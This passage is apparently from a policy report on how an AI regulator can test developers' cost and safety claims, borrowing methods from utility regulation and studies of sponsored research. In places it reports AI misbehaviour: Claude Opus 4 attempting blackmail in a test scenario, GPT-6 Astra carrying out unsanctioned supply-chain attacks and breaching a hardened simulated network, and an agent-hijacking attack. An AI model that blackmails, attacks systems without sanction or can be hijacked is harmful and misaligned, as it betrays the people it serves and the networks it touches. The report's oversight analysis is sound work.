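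Forecasters often underestimate costs when they want a project to go ahead. Harrington and colleagues describe how Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York's infrastructure, won approval for public works by quoting low costs, then raised the figures several-fold once construction had started. Local officials in eight American cities underestimated the cost of new rail lines and greatly overestimated how many people would use them. A developer that offers its own monitoring system as an alternative to the network test would likewise have reason to quote a low price and promise too much.

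Regulators face this temptation too. OMB found that agencies had overestimated the benefits of 19 rules and underestimated those of two, a much clearer pattern than the one for costs. An official who halves A's cost figure because of industry's record but leaves the agency's own estimate of prevented intrusions unchanged is applying only the evidence that favours the rule.

### Research that companies pay for

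Developers also submit studies, and the best evidence on how sponsorship affects such studies comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with those that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would. The review rates the quality of its evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

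On most standard measures of bias, the sponsored studies did no worse than the others, and they more often properly kept patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. Cochrane's reviewers conclude that standard checks of a study's method do not detect whatever causes the difference. For instance, a company could run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak rival. Regulators should therefore ask why a developer chose a safety test, as well as check how carefully it ran the test. They should also check whether the developer's written conclusions match its results, since conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies.

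Tobacco is a much worse case. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of a review did not explain its conclusion.

Because passive smoking is harmful, these counts give the probability of a false reassurance, which officials usually have to guess. Authors with industry links gave one 94 percent of the time. Even if they would always have called a harmless exposure harmless, their reassurance would have been only 1/0.94, or 1.07, times as likely for a harmless exposure as for a harmful one, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. For the other authors, this likelihood ratio was at most 7.5.

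Cigarette makers were more candid in their internal records than in their public statements. In 1963 the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

The kind of document probably explains part of the gap between 1.3 for drug trials and roughly 7 for tobacco reviews (94 percent against 13). A drug trial produces measurements under a protocol, while a literature reviewer decides which studies to believe. Tobacco companies also faced ruin if the public accepted the truth. A developer's test results, with a method fixed in advance, are more like the drug trials. The official should give much less weight to a paper the developer commissions to survey whether AI agents pose a serious threat to company networks, because such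 a paper is closer to a tobacco review.

### Two prices for the EU AI Act

AI regulation has already produced its own dispute over costs. In 2021 the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated for the European Commission what the proposed AI Act would cost companies. They put compliance for a high-risk AI system costing about €170,000 at roughly €29,000 a year, or 17 percent of the system's cost. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, then said in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent.

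Both used the same cost per system, so the gap comes from the share of systems that pay it. A 17 percent surcharge would cut all AI investment by almost 20 percent only if it applied to nearly every system, but the Commission expected the law to class between 5 and 15 percent of systems as high-risk. At 10 percent, if those systems have average costs, the surcharge is 1.7 percent of total spending and the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion. CEPS researchers made this objection in a reply that September, adding that even the 17 percent applied only to a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work.

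The Center also warned that a small company could face costs of up to €400,000. Most of that sum was for setting up a quality management system, which a company that already had one would not need to do.

The Center belongs to a foundation partly funded by technology companies, and the Commission, which paid for the CEPS study, had proposed the law. An official who knew these stakes could have judged which way each figure might lean, but would have had to trace the assumption to learn by how much. Tracing it also turns an argument about price into one about coverage, which the official can settle by reading the rule and counting systems. American agencies made a similar mistake when they got the cost per unit about right but the quantity wrong.

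### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish far more about what their models can do than about what compliance costs them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

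Choosing the best of 27 versions raises the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance alone moves each version's score by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points above their true level on average. In practice the versions differ, so part of the winner's lead is real, but a reader who sees only the top score cannot tell how much.

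The leaderboard's operators disputed the charge of unfairness, replying that any developer could submit more models. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers the study criticized, but neither this nor the operators' reply changes the arithmetic.

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a second-place ranking earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta did disclose that this version was experimental. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when it was added to the ranking.

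These developers selected results to impress customers, but a company can reassure a regulator in the same way, as A could with the ten clean results it chose to report.

Developers have also published information that hurt them, such as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. In spring 2025 the company also withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and then explained what had gone wrong. Users had already noticed the flattery, so admitting it did OpenAI little further harm. But the company also disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because its measurements looked good. Outsiders could not have known that, and it is useful to anyone deciding whether a rule should give testers' judgement more weight.

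Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs of one version of a fictional scenario designed to elicit blackmail. The figure is credible because Anthropic had no need to publish it, although a frightening result can also advertise a powerful product. The figure doesn't measure how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

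These cases show that developers sometimes volunteer bad news, but not how often, because outsiders don't see the bad news that developers withhold. Government testing of the same models can reveal some of it.

### What carries over to AI

Of the findings from other industries, the direction of error is the most likely to apply to AI. Across pollution rules, railways, drug trials and passive smoking, forecasts and conclusions tended to err in their source's favour. It would be surprising if AI developers were an exception, and the leaderboard results suggest that they are not.

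The size of the error in past forecasts does not apply directly to AI. If A forecasts that a test it has never run will cost $5 million, applying the error from Hodges' 12 rules would put the true figure below $2.5 million. But those rules mostly concerned factories, where the limit stayed the same while engineers worked out how to meet it more cheaply. The network test has to become harder as models improve, and testing has become more expensive since 2023. Innovation may make each test cheaper while the rule requires more of them. The 12 rules are also not a random sample, and researchers are drawn to high-profile failures of prediction. Halving A's forecast would be reasonable as one scenario, alongside another in which the cost rises.

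A's invoices are for tests it has already run, whereas the studies found errors in predictions about future compliance. Those findings don't show whether companies falsify records of past spending. Utilities' spending forecasts, which their regulators check against later accounts, are a closer parallel for a firm that reports its costs every year.

It would also be wrong to treat AI developers as tobacco companies by default. Cigarette makers denied a danger that their own staff had recognized, and litigation forced out the documents only decades later. Some AI developers publicize their products' dangers, and they don't know the answers to many questions themselves. The tobacco record is a reason to obtain internal documents before relying on public reassurance, but officials can't infer from it what those documents will contain.

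AI regulators could start collecting their own base rates now. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later comparison, including which data to collect, when they adopt a rule. For the network test, the Commerce official could record each developer's forecast of cost, delay and number of models affected, and the rule could require developers to report the actual figures two years later. The official would then know how far off A's forecasts were and whether B's were more accurate.

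## Testing cost claims with methods from utility regulation

Utility regulators have compared companies' cost forecasts with their later spending for decades, and some have paid or charged companies according to the result. A gas, water or electricity network is usually a local monopoly, so a regulator limits what it may charge. To set the limit, the regulator has to estimate what an efficient company would spend, and the company knows more about that than anyone else. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, now sets the limits for five years at a time under a system called RIIO. Its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Consultation* calls the rewards and penalties that Ofgem attaches to companies' plans "truth telling incentives".

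### Why a network company gains by inflating its forecast

Suppose a company needs £100 million to run its network, and the regulator allows it exactly that. The company keeps half of whatever it doesn't spend, and customers get the other half. Ofgem calls the company's share the sharing factor. If the company finds a cheaper method and spends £90 million, it keeps £5 million as the intended reward for saving money. But if it persuades the regulator to allow £110 million and then spends £100 million, it also keeps £5 million without having saved anything, and its accounts show the same £10 million underspend.

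The regulator could remove the temptation to exaggerate costs by reimbursing whatever the company spends, but the company would then have no reason to economize. Oxera's *Menu regulation*, an explainer from an economics consultancy, describes this trade-off between rewarding efficiency and keeping prices close to costs. Reducing the sharing factor, the share of any underspend that the company keeps, weakens the incentive to exaggerate but also the incentive to save. At 10 percent, the company earns £1 million from a £10 million exaggeration and the same amount from a genuine £10 million saving.

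### Comparing companies with one another

A company gains nothing by inflating its cost forecast if its allowance does not depend on that forecast. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) proposes setting each company's price from the costs of other similar companies. Suppose four networks of equal size spend £90 million, £100 million, £100 million and £110 million, and the regulator allows each one the average of the other three. The cheapest is allowed £103.3 million and keeps the £13.3 million difference. The most expensive is allowed £96.7 million and loses £13.3 million. No network can raise its own allowance by reporting higher costs, and each keeps whatever it saves.

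Shleifer showed that identical companies would then all cut their costs to the efficient level. This result depends on the regulator holding firm when the company with the highest costs says it will go bankrupt, and on the companies not colluding.

Real networks differ, so regulators use statistics to build a benchmark cost, an estimate of what an efficient company of a given kind would spend. Suppose past data fit a formula of £50 million plus £100 per customer. The benchmark for a company with 2.5 million customers is then £300 million, and a request for £330 million is 10 percent above it. The company may be wasteful, or it may have to lay pipes through rock, which the formula leaves out.

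Companies dispute what goes into the formula. In 2026 SGN, which distributes gas in Scotland and southern England, appealed against Ofgem's use of a single formula that combined several causes of cost, equally weighted, into one measure of scale. It also objected that Ofgem had overridden its forecasts for replacing gas mains by applying an industry-wide adjustment. Such appeals go to the CMA, which also reviews mergers. The CMA's *Summary of provisional determinations* (2026), which preceded its final ruling that October, found that Ofgem was not wrong on either point. In an energy appeal, the CMA decides only whether the regulator's decision was wrong on certain legal grounds and does not set the price again, so this finding means that the benchmark was defensible but doesn't establish that it was the best one available.

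Benchmarks can also change a great deal when corrected. In the draft of its current price controls, Ofgem gave Northern Gas Networks a reward for low costs compared with other companies. The reward was worth 37.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of return on shareholders' investment, close to the maximum of 40. In the final version, this became a penalty of 0.4 basis points. The *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) explains that Ofgem had received updated cost information and found an error in its gas distribution model. An AI regulator with a new cost model should publish a draft and let companies look for mistakes before relying on the results.

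Comparing companies' estimates does not help when all of them are biased in the same direction. Ofgem reduces allowances each year by the productivity growth it expects from even the most efficient company. According to ABC Money's *CMA issues summary of final gas network appeal decisions* (2026), each gas distribution network suggested 0.5 percent a year, and Ofgem set 1 percent. Averaging the companies' proposals would have produced 0.5 percent. Over five years, a 1 percent rate cuts an allowance by about 4.9 percent, and a 0.5 percent rate cuts it by about 2.5 percent.

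The companies may have been sincere when they argued that Ofgem was wrong to assume they were insulated from Britain's wider productivity slowdown. Citizens Advice (2026), which has a legal duty to represent energy consumers, replied that productivity estimates based on companies in competitive markets are probably too low for regulated networks. The CMA provisionally accepted Ofgem's figure. Settling the dispute required evidence from outside the industry, because the companies all had the same stake and had given the same answer.

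### Blending the company's forecast with the regulator's

A regulator that doubts its own benchmark can give the company's forecast some weight. Ofgem used to set allowances with a 75/25 rule, which gave three quarters of the weight to its own estimate and one quarter to the company's forecast. If Ofgem's estimate was 100 and the company's forecast was 120, the allowance was 105.

This protects a company whose costs Ofgem has underestimated. If it needs 120, it gets 105 instead of 100. But a company that needs only 100 also gets 105 by claiming 120, and with a sharing factor of one half it keeps 2.5. Every extra £1 million in its forecast earns it £125,000. Under an equal split of the difference it would earn £250,000, so the 75/25 rule halves the gain from exaggerating.

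### Paying for an honest forecast

Menu regulation removes the gain from misstating costs, at least in theory. The regulator offers a set of contracts designed so that a company earns most by choosing the one that matches its true expected cost. Oxera traces the idea to the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. Their simplest model has a low-cost company, a high-cost company and two contracts, one that pays a fixed price and one that largely follows the company's costs. If the fixed price is 100, a company that can do the work for 90 takes it and keeps 10. A company that needs 115 would lose 15, so it prefers the other contract. Each company's choice reveals whether its costs are low or high, although customers pay for that information through the low-cost company's profit.

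British regulators extended this to a continuous range of forecasts. In the simplified menu below, the regulator's benchmark is 100 and the company forecasts f. Under the 75/25 rule, the company's allowance is 75 + 0.25f. Its share of any saving or overspend is 1 − 0.005f, which falls as the forecast rises. It also receives an extra payment of 0.125f − 0.00125f², which is a charge when negative. The company's profit or loss is its share multiplied by the allowance minus actual cost, plus the extra payment.

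| Forecast | Allowance | Company's share | Extra payment | Result if true cost is 80 | Result if true cost is 100 | Result if true cost is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95 | 60% | 2 | 11 | −1 | −13 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 120 | 105 | 40% | −3 | 7 | −1 | −9 |

A company whose true cost is 100 gets 0 if it forecasts 100. If it forecasts 120, it gains 2 from the higher allowance (40 percent of 5) but pays a charge of 3, for a net loss of 1. A company whose true cost is 120 loses 9 if it forecasts 120 and 10 if it forecasts 100. In every cost column, the honest forecast gives the company its best result.

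The algebra shows that this holds for any cost. If the true cost is c, the company's result simplifies to:

75 − c + 0.0025c² − 0.0025(f − c)²

The forecast appears only in the last term, which is zero when f equals c and negative otherwise. The company still has a reason to cut costs after forecasting. If it forecast 100, it keeps half of each pound it saves.

Ofgem ran a scheme of this kind, the Information Quality Incentive, from 2005 until 2021. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) sets out the menu it used for transmission networks. ("Totex" is total expenditure.) A company with a true cost of 100 earned 2.5 by forecasting 100 and 2.0 by forecasting 120, so exaggerating by 20 percent cost it only 0.5 percent of its spending. In the menu for gas distribution, a company that spent £85 million would have earned £12.4 million by forecasting accurately and £12.1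 million by forecasting £105 million.

The 75/25 rule was also unnecessary inside a menu. It raised a company's allowance when its forecast was higher, and the extra payment then had to cancel that benefit. Ofgem showed that it could give companies the same rewards by fixing the allowance at the benchmark and adjusting the extra payment. In the simplified menu above, a company forecasting 120 would get an allowance of 100 instead of 105 and pay a charge of 1 instead of 3.

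### How the menu breaks when forecasts move the benchmark

The calculation assumes that the benchmark stays at 100 whatever the company forecasts. Suppose instead that the company's forecast of 120 makes the regulator doubt its benchmark and raise it to 110. If the regulator scales up every amount in the menu to match, the allowance becomes 112.5, the company's share is about 45 percent, and the charge is about 1.4. A company whose true cost is 100 now earns about 4.3 by exaggerating, compared with 0 for telling the truth.

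A company can profit from exaggerating even if its forecast influences the benchmark much less than that. Claiming 120 becomes profitable once it raises the benchmark by about 2. If each extra pound in the forecast adds only 10 pence to the benchmark, the company does best by forecasting about 110. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from a higher benchmark grows in proportion to it, so any influence at all makes some small exaggeration profitable.

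Regulators can seldom rule out such influence, because much of what they know about costs comes from the companies. Oxera describes a proposal by Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, to base the benchmark for some new investment partly on the companies' first plans. A company could then inflate its first plan to raise the benchmark and submit an honest forecast afterwards.

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) proposed dropping the scheme. Its first reason was that Ofgem's forecast was not wholly independent of the companies' views, and that a company expecting to influence the forecast might value a higher allowance more than it feared the penalty.

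Ofgem also doubted the theory's assumption that companies are indifferent to risk. Suppose a company's cost is equally likely to be 85 or 115. Under the simplified menu, if it forecasts the average of 100, it gains or loses 7.5. If it forecasts 110, it gains 6.5 or loses 7, which is worse on average by 0.25 but makes the possible loss smaller. A company that minds losses more than twice as much as it values gains will choose 110, even if it has no influence on the benchmark.

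The scheme was also hard to explain inside companies. Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies paid their staff for accurate forecasts, so the people preparing the figures may have had no reason to care about the menu. A harsher version would not have helped much. Ofgem calculated that it would have penalized a company only about 1 percent of its spending for a forecast 15 percent above its actual costs.

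The results were also disappointing. Companies in the controls that began between 2013 and 2015 systematically forecast more than they later spent. Ofgem acknowledged in its 2018 workshop slides that part of this gap could reflect real efficiency, which the scheme was also meant to encourage, so the gap alone does not prove that the menu failed. The stronger objection is that the menu was supposed to reveal how much of the gap was exaggeration, and nobody could tell.

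### What Ofgem uses now

For the controls that began in 2021, Ofgem tied the sharing factor to how well it could check a company's costs. It set the share at 50 percent for costs it could estimate independently and 15 percent for costs where it relied more on the company's word, then averaged the two, weighted by value. In Ofgem's illustration, it can check half of a company's £1,000 million plan, so the company's overall share is 32.5 percent. If the company inflates its forecast by £10 million, it keeps £3.25 million, compared with £5 million at a 50 percent share. The arrangement rewards lower figures and also evidence that Ofgem can verify, because such evidence raises the company's share.

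A separate Business Plan Incentive had four parts, which Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) summarizes. Ofgem penalized incomplete plans, rewarded promises of extra value for consumers, removed poorly justified costs and charged companies 10 percent of those costs as a penalty, and rewarded forecasts below its benchmark. National Grid's electricity transmission company was penalized £64.1 million, or 1.19 percent of its allowed spending. The promises of extra value were the least successful part. According to Ofgem's 2023 consultation, only 3 percent of the promises proposed in gas distribution and in transmission earned a reward.

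The reward for forecasting below the benchmark addressed a weakness in comparing companies' costs. In the 2021 controls, a company that asked for more than the benchmark got only the benchmark, but one that asked for less got only what it asked for. Without the reward, even the most efficient company would have had a reason to exaggerate. If it needed £90 million and the benchmark was £100 million, an honest forecast would have earned it nothing, while a forecast of £100 million would have let it keep half of the £10 million it didn't spend.

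The current gas and transmission price controls, which run from April 2026 to March 2031, keep a simpler Business Plan Incentive. A company that omits required information loses 20 basis points. For costs that Ofgem can compare across companies, the reward is at most 40 basis points and the penalty at most 10. For costs specific to one company, and for the overall quality of the plan, the reward and penalty are each at most 20. Ofgem explains that the penalty for comparable costs is small because a company above the benchmark has little power to raise its own allowance. Other regulators should likewise reserve their toughest treatment for claims that they cannot check against another company's figures.

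No company failed the test of completeness. Overall results ranged from a penalty of 11.6 basis points for SGN, worth £16.8 million over five years, to a reward of 11.8 basis points for SP Transmission, worth £12.5 million. These sums are modest. A company that kept half of any underspend could recover SGN's penalty by overstating its costs by about £34 million without being noticed, in an industry to which Ofgem awarded £14.8 billion.

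The incentive rewards low, well-justified forecasts and ambitious promises, but it does not directly reward accuracy. A company that forecasts too little has to bear part of the overspend later. A study commissioned by Northern Gas Networks argued that the incentive gave too little weight to companies' records of delivering on cost and quality. Ofgem said it would keep exploring the incentive's design for future controls but refused to change it for this one, because the companies had already submitted their plans and a new rule could no longer affect their behaviour. An AI regulator that wants to score forecasts should therefore announce the scoring before companies submit them.

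Ofgem can avoid forecasting some costs. When it knows the cost of a unit of work but not how many units a company will need, it can fix the unit price and adjust the allowance to the number of units. In electricity transmission, it initially approved £10.7 billion and will release more as needs become clearer. The companies may need over £70 billion in total. Ofgem plans similar adjustments for the local electricity networks, whose plans for 2028 to 2033 are due this month, according to T&D World's *Ofgem Sets Framework for Electricity Distribution Investment in ED3 Price Control Period*.

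### Contesting the figures in a US rate case

American states rely more on procedure. A privately owned utility that wants to raise its prices usually has to bring a rate case, a trial-like proceeding before a state commission. It files its accounts and sworn written testimony, and must prove that the new prices are just and reasonable. The commission's staff, large customers and, in most states, a publicly funded consumer advocate can demand documents and written answers (discovery), present their own experts, and cross-examine the utility's witnesses. The commission must base its decision on the resulting record.

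Suppose a utility says that a new substation will cost $50 million. The utility bears the burden of proof, so it loses if it cannot support the figure. Through discovery, the consumer advocate obtains the contractors' bids and finds one for $38 million. Under cross-examination, the utility's engineer has to explain why the company rejected that bid, and may have a good reason, such as the contractor's lack of experience building substations. The advocate matters because each household would save too little to justify hiring a lawyer and an engineer.

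A utility's burden of proof is lighter in practice than it sounds. Many commissions presume that a utility spent its money prudently until someone raises a serious doubt, so they usually approve costs that nobody challenges. Utilities can generally recover reasonable rate-case expenses from their customers, who therefore pay for both the utility's lawyers and the consumer advocate. Many cases settle, so the commission may never test the disputed figures.

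Britain has some of the same elements. Citizens Advice took part in the energy appeals of 2021 and 2023 as well as this year's. In water, five companies rejected Ofwat's price limits for 2025 to 2030 and asked for an independent group appointed by the CMA to set new ones. The CMA's *Final decision on disputed price controls for 5 water companies* reports that the group rejected 83 percent of the increases the companies sought. This shows why a regulator should not treat a company's appeal as a sign that the regulator's limits were too tight. The figure does not measure how much the companies exaggerated, because they may have believed their case and the group may have erred.

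US agencies normally write rules without trial-like hearings. Such hearings can make rulemaking very slow. The Food and Drug Administration once held them on whether peanut butter had to contain 87 or 90 percent peanuts, and the dispute lasted about a decade. AI models would change many times in that period.

The Commerce official could still borrow the most useful parts. The official could send Developer A written questions about its $5 million figure, publish the answers with trade secrets removed, and invite others to reply. A developer that wanted the official to use its figure instead of the benchmark would have to support it with records. The official could also pay an independent team to contest AI developers' cost claims, since no public body now has that job.

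### What an AI regulator can borrow

AI developers and network companies have different reasons to exaggerate costs. A network company wants a larger allowance, so every extra pound helps it. A developer has no allowance, and gains from a high cost figure only if the regulator responds by dropping, delaying or weakening a requirement. It therefore has most to gain from exaggerating when the decision is close, which is when the official should check costs most carefully. Utility methods test only what a requirement costs, so they cannot show whether the network test predicts real attacks.

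Itemized costs transfer well. The hypothetical breakdown below itemizes Developer A's and Developer B's claims and applies the earlier corrections to their staff costs.

| Item ($ million per model) | A's claim | A adjusted | B's claim | B adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Computing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Outside contractors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

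After the adjustments, the developers agree about staff costs and nearly agree about computing costs. Contractors account for $1.2 million of the remaining $1.5 million gap, so the official's main remaining question is why A's contractor costs more. If the contractor bought ten unpublished software vulnerabilities at the prices Axios reported, those purchases would account for between $0.5 million and $1 million of the gap. The official would then have to decide whether the rule needs a test that difficult.

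An official can apply Ofgem's distinction between checkable and uncheckable costs to a table of testing costs. The official can check computing costs against cloud providers' public prices and contractors' charges against quotes from other firms, but has to rely more on the developer for the hours its staff spent. The official can also follow Ofgem in separating unit costs from volumes, by estimating the cost of one test now and counting the models later instead of guessing their number.

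Comparing total costs across developers is a much weaker test. If six developers supply figures and the official's formula accounts for the number of models, their size and the developer's experience, the official has to estimate four numbers from six observations, and the formula could fit almost any figures. The developers also differ more than gas networks do, since one may sell chatbots to consumers while another gives its models away.

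Electricity transmission is a closer parallel to AI, because Britain has only three large transmission companies and Ofgem recognizes that it can compare their costs only to a limited extent. It could check fewer of their costs independently than in gas distribution, and for the 2021 controls it set National Grid's sharing factor at 33 percent, compared with 49 or 50 percent for the gas distributors. An AI regulator should similarly compare developers on narrow items, such as the hours needed to set up one simulated network, and rely less on comparisons of total costs. It should also be cautious about treating agreement among developers as confirmation, given the gas networks' identical productivity figures.

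A regulator can score forecasts without having power over prices. The menu worked as a scoring rule with financial penalties, since a company lost 0.0025 times the square of its error. An AI regulator could calculate errors in the same way and publish them. If A forecast $5 million for a new version of the test and spent $3 million, while B forecast $1 million and spent $2 million, the official would know that both had erred in the direction that suited their interests. One result from each would be weak evidence, but after several rounds the official could widen or shift the range around each developer's next forecast.

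Publishing scores is a weaker incentive than a payment, and a developer may accept a bad score if its forecast stops an expensive rule. A developer could also spend more than it needs to so that its costs match its forecast, though an itemized account would help the official notice this. No scores will be available before the first rule takes effect unless the official asks for forecasts of tests that developers already plan to run.

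Full menus are the hardest method to transfer because they depend on payments, which an AI safety regulator rarely controls. It does not set developers' prices or share in their savings. Without money to offer, it might be tempted to offer leniency, such as an easier test for any developer that says the full one is too expensive. Since developers would not be charged for high forecasts, as they would be under a full menu, they would all have a reason to claim high costs.

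A government with a suitable laboratory could offer developers a simple menu: run the network test themselves, or have the government run it for a fee of, say, $3 million. A developer that really expected to spend $5 million on its own test would save $2 million by accepting the government's offer, while one that expected to spend $1 million would refuse. If Developer A claimed $5 million and still refused, it would have to explain why. It might have a good explanation, since the laboratory would need access to an unreleased model.

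## Checking a firm's claims against other sources

Itemized costs and internal records both come from the developer, so an official who relies on them alone is checking the developer's statements against each other. A cross-check compares a claim with evidence that does not depend on the developer. The official first words the claim so that evidence could contradict it, then looks for sources that might do so and checks whether they are independent. If the results disagree, the official has to explain why, because sources that seem to conflict have often measured different things.

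### Wording a claim so that it could fail

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the best aligned in the world, where "aligned" roughly means doing what people intend. On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both statements could be true, because AISI compared Astra with older OpenAI models on one behaviour. OpenAI's claim covers every developer's models and doesn't specify a behaviour, so no single test could refute it.

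OpenAI defines its "Critical" rating for cyber capability much more usefully. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new way to attack hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. A test that Astra failed would hardly refute that statement, so an official should check the stronger claim that Astra meets the definition.

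Developer A's statement that the network test "found nothing alarming" also needs rewording. It would be better to say that A's newest model, with its safeguards off, never gained administrator control of the simulated network in 12 runs. A single run in which the model gained control would refute that claim. The official should decide which results would count against the claim before seeing any, because A could otherwise explain away almost any result.

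### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose an official puts the probability that a model can break into company networks at 0.30, and two reports each conclude that it can, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the official multiplies the ratios to get 16, and the probability rises to 0.87. If both rest on the same data, the second report adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 4 and the probability rises only to 0.63.

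Often the official can't tell whether the second report is independent or repeats the first. Suppose the chance of each is even, and each report would reach its conclusion with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. Both reports then appear with probability 0.72 if the claim is true (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.64) and 0.12 if it is false (half of 0.2 plus half of 0.04). The ratio of these is 6, which is much closer to the 4 for a single report than to the 16 for two independent ones, so an official who even suspects copying should take away most of the second report's weight.

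Press coverage of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, shows how easily copies of one report accumulate. CTech and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* both took the news that OpenAI had closed the team from the Financial Times. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an incident database entry, is an AI-generated summary of a press article. An official who gave each of the three a likelihood ratio of 4 would multiply the odds by 64, although all three may rest on one newspaper's reporting. The Next Web later added a note acknowledging that it should have sought comment before publishing and stating that one part of the story, the transfer of the work to senior staff in existing teams, is undisputed. Repeated reports of the change do not test the separate claim that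 it weakened oversight.

To judge whether sources are independent, regulators should ask who collected the data, who funded the work, who chose the question and who supplied the model. Two evaluators with different funders can still make the same error if the developer gave both the same unrepresentative version of the model.

### A government test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a check on OpenAI's rating. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted route to the target. AISI told the models to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled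 form of the password, from the most protected part of the network, and gave them no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20, so luck probably doesn't explain this result. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, failed every time. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, and this behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both are Critical.

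The result fits the second part of OpenAI's definition, about attacking hardened targets from a general goal, but a setup error weakens this evidence. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and still failed, the comparison between the models still holds, but the description "from start to finish" is in doubt. The network also had automated defences but no security team, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

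A second evaluator, Irregular, tested models' ability to find unknown flaws in real products. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges graded Easy, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, Elite. These results confirm a large improvement but do not establish that Astra meets the first part of the definition. Astra also scored higher on Hard than on Medium, so the grades may not measure what is difficult for a model.

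Together, the two checks make OpenAI's rating credible, but they are weaker evidence about how far to trust its reassurances. OpenAI had said its model might be very dangerous, and outsiders found that the danger was real. A developer that is accurate about alarming abilities may still be too optimistic about its safeguards.

AISI's figures would also help the Commerce official check what the network test costs. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000. Developer A's $1 million for computing and Developer B's $0.7 million had seemed to support each other, but both are so much higher than AISI's figures that they need explaining. AISI counted only the use of the models, while A and B may have included the servers for the simulated network, or the computing used to prepare many versions of a model. The official could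 ask A how many runs its $1 million bought, since at AISI's lower price it would pay for almost 6,000. AISI's figures also leave out the five months it needed to design its network, so they don't show that the whole test is cheap.

### What government testers can miss

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Once two models pass a test every time, it can no longer show which is more capable, and AISI believes both models' abilities probably exceed what it measured. Passing proves that a model can do something under the test's conditions, but a model may fail only because the testers lacked time or skill.

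OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further work, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, a regulator could have cited a government test as evidence that the flaws were harmless. Before relying on a clean result, an official should therefore ask how long the test lasted.

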